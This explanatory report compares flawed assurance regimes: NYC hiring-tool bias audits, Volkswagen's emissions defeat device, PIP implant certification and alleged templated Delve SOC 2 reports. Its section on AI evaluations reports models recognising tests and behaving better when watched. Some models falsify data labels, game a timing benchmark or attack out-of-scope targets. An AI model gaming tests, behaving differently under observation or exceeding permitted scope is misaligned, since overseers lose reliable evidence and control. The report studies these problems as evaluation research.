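if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the invented example, suppose another 100 people had not stated their sex. If all were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 180/500 to 280/500, or 36 to 56 per cent. Compared with the men's 50 per cent, that gives an impact ratio between 0.72 and 1.12, instead of the published 0.90.

By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could in fact have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, as the method assumes. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Even so, a published ratio of 0.85 deserves some caution when many applicants are unknown.

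### One vendor's audit for many employers

An audit must normally use historical data on how the tool treated real applicants. The data may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The vendor can arrange the audit and collect the data, so one audit may serve dozens of customers.

There are good reasons to pool data from several employers. A firm that receives 60 applications a year can't produce meaningful statistics about 14 combinations of sex and race, and a large pool may reveal problems that no single employer would notice. But the pool can also hide what happens at one employer. Suppose an employer's version of the tool selects 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.50. The employer adds these 400 people to a pool in which the tool selected half of 19,800 men and half of 19,800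 women. The ratio for the whole pool is 0.995, and the employer may publish that figure.

Employers that share an audit don't need to hire for the same kind of job. A hospital could rely on an audit based mostly on applicants for shop jobs, as long as it supplied some data of its own. This matters because employers often set their own cut-off scores, and the right qualifications differ between jobs.

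Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in audits published by different employers. They thought reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but a job applicant reading one of these reports usually can't tell how much of it concerns the employer that published it.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The department sets no requirements for this data, except that the summary should explain where it came from. About 16 per cent of the published reports used test data. In some, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not provide any evidence about how the tool treats people. In others, the data gave every group the same selection rate.

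Auditors do not all calculate the impact ratio in the same way. No ratio should exceed 1, because the most selected group is the reference, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did. The auditors had evidently chosen a different reference group, which makes the other ratios look better. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 42 per cent, the third group's ratio is 0.70 when the first group is the reference but 0.84 when the second is.

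Auditors can also influence the result through their choice of data. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would never do this. Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit, and one client with no data on sex had assumed an even split. Vendors were often reluctant to share data, and the law does not require them to.

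### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits the way a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

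They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, or may have decided that theirs carries too little weight to be covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

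Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said in interviews that many tools, possibly most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with low ratios from its website before the study began and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

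The law gives employers a financial reason not to publish their ratios. One violation that lasts a whole year costs at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.65 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more, so a company's lawyers might reasonably decide that not publishing is the cheaper risk.

### The State Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

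RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since the Comptroller's staff shared some of the Cornell researchers' uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, the large difference suggests that the department had missed problems that an outsider could find.

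The department depended heavily on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only three of 12 test calls to the city's information line reached the right place. Even a good phone line would not have produced many complaints, because applicants often don't know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). So the people best placed to complain are those whose employer has already given them the required notice.

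The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists automated decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

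Illinois has a more direct rule, which employers can't meet by publishing a ratio. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### A disclosure or a badge

Local Law 144 makes most sense as a narrow disclosure rule. It puts numbers in public that employers would otherwise keep private, so that others can use them. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated ratios, compared employers and published all the data. In their larger, later collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the published results are not all flattering. None of these low ratios came from the comparison by sex alone, which is a good argument for requiring figures by race, and by race and sex combined.

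The audits may also have changed what some employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided against them for jobs in New York City. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law, despite its flaws, had got clients to think about responsible AI. Neither account is evidence that hiring has become fairer, because nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software are less biased.

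People can also treat the audit as a seal of approval and ask fewer questions. Early news coverage reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racist or sexist bias, which the law has never required. One tool's dashboard showed green for every result, although the audit used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group or disclose whether any data were missing.

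One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had marked anything as failed. They recommend that future laws require verdicts under published guidelines, so that ordinary readers can understand the result. Without such guidelines, the auditor decides what "passed" means, and its client is paying for the report.

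Whether the same audit can serve both purposes depends largely on whether it includes the counts. With them, an employer considering a tool can recalculate the ratios, check how many applicants are missing, and ask the vendor for results from similar jobs. It can then run the tool on its own past applicants, using its own cut-off score, and would learn more about its hiring than it could from the vendor's pooled ratio.

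## Volkswagen's defeat device and products that recognise a test

Volkswagen misled regulators on purpose, whereas a pooled hiring audit can mislead an employer even if everyone involved was honest. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The test was repeatable and covered the complete product, two advantages that many AI benchmarks lack, but its results were still poor evidence of how the cars performed on the road.

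### A driving cycle that software could recognise

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, an authority has to approve the type after tests on sample vehicles, a process called type approval. Until 2017, the emissions test used the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30 °C, while a driver followed a published speed profile for 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 km. The driving was gentle, with one acceleration to 50 km/h taking 26 seconds. The United States used a different cycle, but the car was also driven on rollers at speeds set for each second.

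A fixed test cycle lets two laboratories test the same car and compare their results, but it also lets a programmer know exactly what a test looks like. According to the US violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the driver barely touches the steering wheel. When the inputs matched a test, the car limited its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Otherwise it switched to settings that let much more NOx through.

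### Three cars on the road

The discovery began with a small contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to know how diesel cars sold in the United States performed in real driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the engineers at West Virginia University who did the work, recall asking for about $194,000 and receiving about $69,000. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) later reported driving three diesel cars over set routes with portable instruments that measured the exhaust.

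Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had met the standard on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well, so it was possible for a diesel car to meet the standard in ordinary driving.

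Three cars are too few to estimate the emissions of a whole fleet, and exhaust readings can't show why a car pollutes. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted to the software only after US regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

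On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat device software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

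### The Court of Justice's definition of a defeat device

EU law had banned defeat devices since 2007. The definition covers any part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and responds by making the emission controls less effective in normal use. In case C-693/18, a French court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply this definition to a manufacturer it called X. The Court gave its judgment on 17 December 2020. An opinion published by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) describes the judgment as the Court's first interpretation of "defeat device".

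The Court ruled that a manufacturer may not install a device that systematically improves emission control during approval tests (press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-693/18*, 2020). Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains that the device remains illegal even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road, and that the manufacturer can't justify it by arguing that it keeps the engine from ageing or clogging up, because the exception for protecting the engine is much narrower.

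In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court considered software that kept one emission control fully active only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. A laboratory at 20 to 30 °C is always within this temperature range, but European roads in winter are usually colder. Although the software didn't detect tests, the Court treated it as a defeat device too, since lower temperatures are normal in the EU.

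### Passing the test without cheating

A manufacturer can also pass the test and pollute on the road without any software of this kind. Take an invented engine with two possible settings, and a limit of 80 mg of NOx per kilometre on the laboratory cycle:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cycle | 70 mg/km | 85 mg/km |
| Fast motorway driving | 400 mg/km | 150 mg/km |

Setting B is much cleaner on the motorway, but the manufacturer can sell the car only with setting A. The car runs the same way in the laboratory and on the road, so an investigator who searches its software will find no defeat device, and the engineers can publish every detail of their work. The harm comes from a test cycle with too little fast driving.

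Road measurements suggest that the gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT (2014) collected data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km, and found that they emitted on average about seven times the EU limit. ICCT (2017) reported that, across 11 major markets, light diesel vehicles that had passed laboratory tests emitted 2.3 times the limit in real driving. These averages combine cheating with legal tuning, so they can't show how much each contributed.

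### Road tests, checks on sold cars and powers to retest

The EU's main reform was to add a road test, measured with portable instruments, which new types of car have had to pass since September 2017 in addition to a more realistic laboratory cycle. At first the road limit for NOx was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg/km instead of 80; the EU later tightened it. An EU working group had been preparing road tests before the scandal, and most of the organisations that gave ICCT its European data were members. Regulators therefore already knew that the laboratory test was unrealistic.

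A second reform, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, has applied since September 2020. Under the old system, a manufacturer that passed the approval test had little reason to expect another. Now each EU state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered there in the previous year, and a fifth of the checks must concern emissions. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

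Within a week of its notice to Volkswagen, the US EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The agency declined to tell them what the tests were.

Road tests reduce both problems, because they include driving that the old cycle left out and vary too much for software to match against one profile. But they still limit temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can tune a car to those limits. Checks on cars already sold help address this, provided the authority chooses the cars and the conditions.

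### Models that recognise an evaluation

Language models can sometimes tell from a task that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it thought they were testing it, and had asked them to be honest about what was happening.

The simplest measurement counts how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a count by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different method, which Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews each transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far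 awareness of the test appears in the transcript and affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic counts the transcripts that score at least 6.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Samples whose reasoning mentions a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | The same | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Transcripts in which awareness affects a choice | 36% |
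| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The two companies' figures are not comparable. Apollo's count misses a model that recognises the test without mentioning it, and includes one that mentions the test but does not change its behaviour. Anthropic's method in principle deals with both problems, but it depends on how well the tools read the model's internal state. Within each company, the newer model scored higher.

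The trend has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a decline, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it.

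OpenAI also tracks "metagaming", a wider category that covers reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task, such as how a grader will mark the answer. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. In its September system card, the company reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. Oversight gaming matters more to a regulator, because a model that recognises a test but behaves as usual still gives a valid result.

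### What recognition does to the score

One of Apollo's tests gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time to run the tests.

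A rough calculation shows how much awareness would be needed to explain the improvement. Suppose the model never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. If it does so in a share *a* of runs, and the measured rate is *r*, then its rate in the other runs is

r / (1 − a)

With *r* at 0.17 per cent and *a* at 41.1 per cent, the result is about 0.29 per cent, which is still very low. The rate in the other runs would reach Sol's 36 per cent only if *a* were about 99.5 per cent. The awareness Astra put into words therefore can't explain much of the improvement. Silent recognition could, but only if the model recognised nearly every run as a test. The calculation applies Apollo's average for all its tests to a single task, so it is only a guide.

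A better approach is to change what the model believes and see how its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment that removed the remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased, so the remarks had been helping to limit it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did the opposite with Claude Fable 5.2. The task contained a tempting shortcut, planted as a trap, and the model took it in 34 per cent of runs. With one added sentence telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. Because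 such measurements are expensive, the author tested only one change to the instructions, the one that had seemed most telling in earlier work. Even so, the experiment measures the effect that cheema complains is missing from Anthropic's system card.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the exercises would overstate the danger. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before going outside the permitted scope.

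Anthropic has tried to make its test scenarios more realistic by rewriting those in which a model says it is being tested. This should remove some obvious clues, but it may also favour scenarios in which the model notices the test and doesn't mention it. If models say less often that they are being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that they believe the scenarios are real.

### Tuning to benchmarks

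Developers can also raise a score without the model recognising the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

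Choosing the best of many results gives an inflated result, even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions are each rated with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. The same arithmetic applies to a Chinese company that keeps drawing samples from its question bank until one passes.

The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30 per cent. Companies can train models on such data and learn what voters like. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that any developer could submit several versions.

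The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on the Arena was an experimental one, tuned for conversation. Meta had released a different version to the public, which ranked around 32nd when the Arena tested it. A customer who chose Maverick for its ranking would therefore have got a different product from the one tested. This was not a hidden defeat device, because Meta's announcement had labelled the higher-ranked version experimental.

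Test questions sometimes end up in the training data. This can happen unintentionally, because benchmarks are often published on the web, where developers collect text on a huge scale. To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems that closely matched a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, although the best models showed little drop. A high score on public questions can therefore reflect memory, ability or both, and only new questions can distinguish between them.

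More recent evidence is less systematic. In September, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI hadn't even said how many questions were in one of its internal tests. The experts' suspicion isn't proof, and there are good reasons to repeat a test. Later that month OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health evaluations that it had configured wrongly. An outsider would need a record of every run to tell whether a test was repeated to correct an error or to get a higher score.

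Models can now do some of the tuning themselves. In another of peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program. It tailored its solution to the evaluation's examples and did part of the work where the timer didn't count it. The model scored well even though the program wasn't good, and its developer didn't have to do anything.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise a test. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models to do so, and the speaker in the FAR.AI talk thought that the models' awareness of being tested had emerged from different stages of training in different models. Intent matters when deciding whether to punish a company, but much less when deciding whether a score predicts how a product will behave in use, because the scores are just as misleading if a model learned by accident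 to behave better in tests.

A model's ability to recognise a test is less of a problem if it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Likewise, Volkswagen's software would have been harmless if it had detected tests without changing the car's emissions controls. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently in this way, and allows it to say when it suspects a test.

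AI evaluators can write new tests every month, a clear advantage over those who tested cars on a fixed cycle. In a similar approach, OpenAI drew half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak evaluations for GPT-6 Astra from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. However, scores from different versions of a test are hard to compare, as OpenAI warns about its older system cards.

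Keeping a test secret works well against memorised questions, and fairly well against tuning, as long as the developer can't submit 27 versions and pick the best. It works less well against models that recognise a test. A model can detect that an email thread looks invented, or that a password has been left in a suspiciously convenient place, even if it has never seen the scenario before.

A system monitored in use has no test to recognise. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. But monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and the company doing the monitoring usually has the most to lose from a bad result.

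Hiring software in use would also be harder for outsiders to check than a Volkswagen was for the West Virginia engineers. The engineers could get a car without the manufacturer's help, and their instruments measured its emissions in grams. A researcher checking hiring software would need the applications, the rankings and the recruiters' decisions, all of which belong to the employer, and would then have to judge which rejected applicants should have been interviewed.

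## Breast implants, Delve and certificates issued without examining the product

The laboratories that passed Volkswagen's diesels measured their exhaust, but the company that certified PIP breast implants mainly examined the manufacturer's procedures and did not notice that the implants contained the wrong silicone. More recently, a former client of Delve, a start-up that sells software for security audits, has alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before anyone had examined the evidence. Delve denies this.

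### TÜV Rheinland's visits to the implant factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used low-grade industrial silicone in its breast implants instead of medical-grade silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains. French authorities discovered this in 2010, and the company became insolvent. Estimates of how many women worldwide received PIP implants range from about 300,000 to 400,000, although some of those implants contained the approved silicone.

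PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. The EU directive then in force allowed the manufacturer to choose a procedure based on quality assurance. TÜV examined the design file and audited the quality system, which covered how PIP bought materials, made the implants and checked them. PIP itself then declared that its implants conformed. TÜV had to return periodically to see whether PIP was following its own procedures. The directive let it make unannounced visits and order tests, but did not generally require either.

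TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. A manufacturer that knows when inspectors are coming can hide the wrong silicone and lay out records for the right one. TÜV couldn't detect the fraud from the design file either, because the file described the silicone that PIP was supposed to use.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have found the fraud if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. A factory that sells 100,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of silicone, needs 30 tonnes of silicone. If its invoices show purchases of only 8 tonnes of the approved silicone, and it had little in stock, most of the implants must contain something else. An auditor can do this calculation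 without a laboratory. Forged invoices could hide the shortfall, unless the auditor also asked the supplier how much it had delivered.

### The Court of Justice's answer in C-219/15

The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of TÜV. The EU court answered in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. These included making sure that the manufacturer followed the approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could remain in force.

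This rule is weak because an auditor who looks at very little is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. Evidence can also come from outside, such as surgeons' reports of ruptured implants, but by then patients are already being harmed.

The Court also held that the notified body's role was to protect the people who receive the devices. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages directly from the body. National courts must not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones, or make them impossible to win in practice.

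### Different results in Germany and France

In June 2017 the German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim, because nothing had come to light that would have obliged TÜV to investigate further. In February 2020 the same court took a broader view in a case brought by a health insurer. It held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

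In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) said the company had had "a nightmare time" in national courts. In October 2018 France's highest civil court set aside the Aix decision, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

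So two women with the same implants and the same certificate could have very different chances of compensation depending on where they sued. This mattered a great deal to them because PIP was insolvent.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made these audits compulsory, but only at least once every five years. During the audit, the notified body must test a sample of devices or material from production, devices taken from the market, or both. Five years is a long gap, but manufacturers can no longer know when the next audit will come.

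### What a SOC 2 report covers

Delve's business depends on SOC 2 reports, which businesses in the United States commonly request before they let another company handle their data. In a SOC 2 engagement, a certified public accountant (CPA) examines a company's controls, the measures it takes to protect data and keep its systems reliable. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. A report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

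In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that in a SOC 2 report an accountant gives an opinion on one company's controls, with the same level of assurance as an audit of the company's accounts. There is no "SOC 2 certification", although many companies advertise one. Two SOC 2 reports may cover quite different things, so a reader has to open the report to find out what was examined.

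A Type I report covers whether controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Suppose the hiring company from the earlier sections promises to cancel departing employees' passwords within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor would check on 1 March that the company had a workable procedure for this. For a Type II report, the auditor might take 20 of the 50 people who left between March and August and compare their last working days with the dates their access ended.

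The company describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to choose the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. If the company or its software supplier writes the conclusions, the reader gets their opinion under an accountant's name.

Compliance software can speed up this work without replacing the auditor. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, auditors can use such tools to connect to a client's systems and pull data into a central dashboard instead of collecting dozens of screenshots. In the password example, software could compare the staff list with the list of active accounts every night. That would cover all 50 departures instead of the 20 in the auditor's sample.

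Most of the software suppliers can't issue the report because they are not accounting firms. Some therefore refer clients to a network of accounting firms, a few of which may sign very large numbers of reports. The article appeared in February 2026, a month before the allegations against Delve. In it, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained of templated reports, any five of which would differ only in the client's logo.

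### The allegations against Delve

Two students who had left MIT founded Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI to get companies ready for security audits in days, and investors valued it at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous former client published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an article based on the client's experience and on hundreds of draft reports that the company had exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The article alleges that the company supplied false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and passed the reports to firms that signed them without a real audit.

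The author says that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three invented security incidents for a training exercise, and the same ten risks for every client. A client could accept each with a click. Delve also allegedly marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. The author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and did not tell its customers.

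According to DeepDelver, 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contain the same sentence about software that scans devices. This is the best-known figure from the leak, and it is often misreported. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, for example, describes 493 of 494 reports as nearly identical. Another sentence, which has a grammatical mistake, appears in 492 reports. These counts strongly suggest a common template, but they don't measure how much of the whole text is the same, and using a common template for descriptions isn't fraud.

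More seriously, DeepDelver found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions, the tests and their results before the client had supplied its signature, a description of its business or a diagram of its network. One draft had the letter "g" in place of the company's name but still included an auditor's report.

All 259 Type II reports also state that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because nobody had reported one. The sentence is missing the same word each time ("because there no security incidents"). They all contain similar statements about customers who left and changes in key staff.

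None of these companies may have had an incident to report. If each had a 99 per cent chance of having no incident in the period, and the chances were independent, all 259 would have none about 7 per cent of the time. It is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of losing none, the chance that this was true of all 259 would be 0.8²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 10²⁵. Either the drafts contained standard wording that somebody meant to correct later, or the conclusions were false for many companies.

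DeepDelver argues that nobody corrected it. The author compared one client's draft with its final report, found that only the auditor's digital signature was new, and says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Anyone can check the counts, because the author published the leaked files. The claims about what the auditors did or failed to do are harder to check, because the leak doesn't include their working papers, which would be the best evidence.

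### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, first denied the claims around the new year, in an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces. He wrote that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and that the clients' audits remained valid. In a video on 3 April, he and co-founder Selin Kocalar called the allegations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kaushik said the posts relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

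Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, as Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported. Templates could explain the repeated descriptions, but not why a verdict was in place before the client had described its system, unless the auditors later replaced that verdict. Delve also said that it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors made the decisions (quoted in Infinity Compliance, 2026). But DeepDelver's allegation is that Delve wrote the reports and others signed them.

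The start-up programme Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors. WeMoral reports a class action. These steps do not prove the allegations, since an investor or a client may leave simply to protect its reputation.

The AICPA responded by changing its peer reviews, in which accountants from another firm periodically examine a sample of a firm's engagements. In May 2026, it warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Where the risk seems high, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports. If a firm has used the same risk assessments, sample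 sizes and tests regardless of the client, the reviewers will probably conclude that the engagements did not meet professional standards.

Comparing reports helps because copied text can look reasonable in a single file. If a firm copies 60 per cent of its reports from one template, a random sample of five would contain at least two copies about 91 per cent of the time. If it copies only 30 per cent, the figure falls to about 47 per cent, so a firm that copies occasionally has a fair chance of escaping notice.

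The guidance doesn't name Delve, and the AICPA's concern about fast, cheap reports predates the allegations. Since June, its staff have planned to contact the people who lead peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. But peer review doesn't cover firms that never enrolled. Pawlicki says that unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports as CPAs, and licensed CPAs who avoid peer review, are breaking state law, so enforcement is left to the states.

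### Who pays the certifier and who can sue it

| | PIP and TÜV Rheinland | SOC 2 reports through Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The client, for a package arranged by Delve |
| What the certifier sees | The design file, procedures and whatever the factory shows on announced visits | Evidence and conclusions prepared on Delve's platform |
| Who relies on the result | Patients, surgeons and hospitals | The client's business customers and the people whose data it holds |
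| Who may be liable | The manufacturer, and the notified body where national law allows it | The auditor, the software supplier and the client, depending on what each knew and promised |

In both cases, the company chose its own certifier, and the people at risk had no say. That gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, but it can't be the whole explanation. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their annual accounts, and Pawlicki says that most SOC reports are done properly. Peer review, the threat of a lawsuit and the risk of losing a professional licence can all deter leniency.

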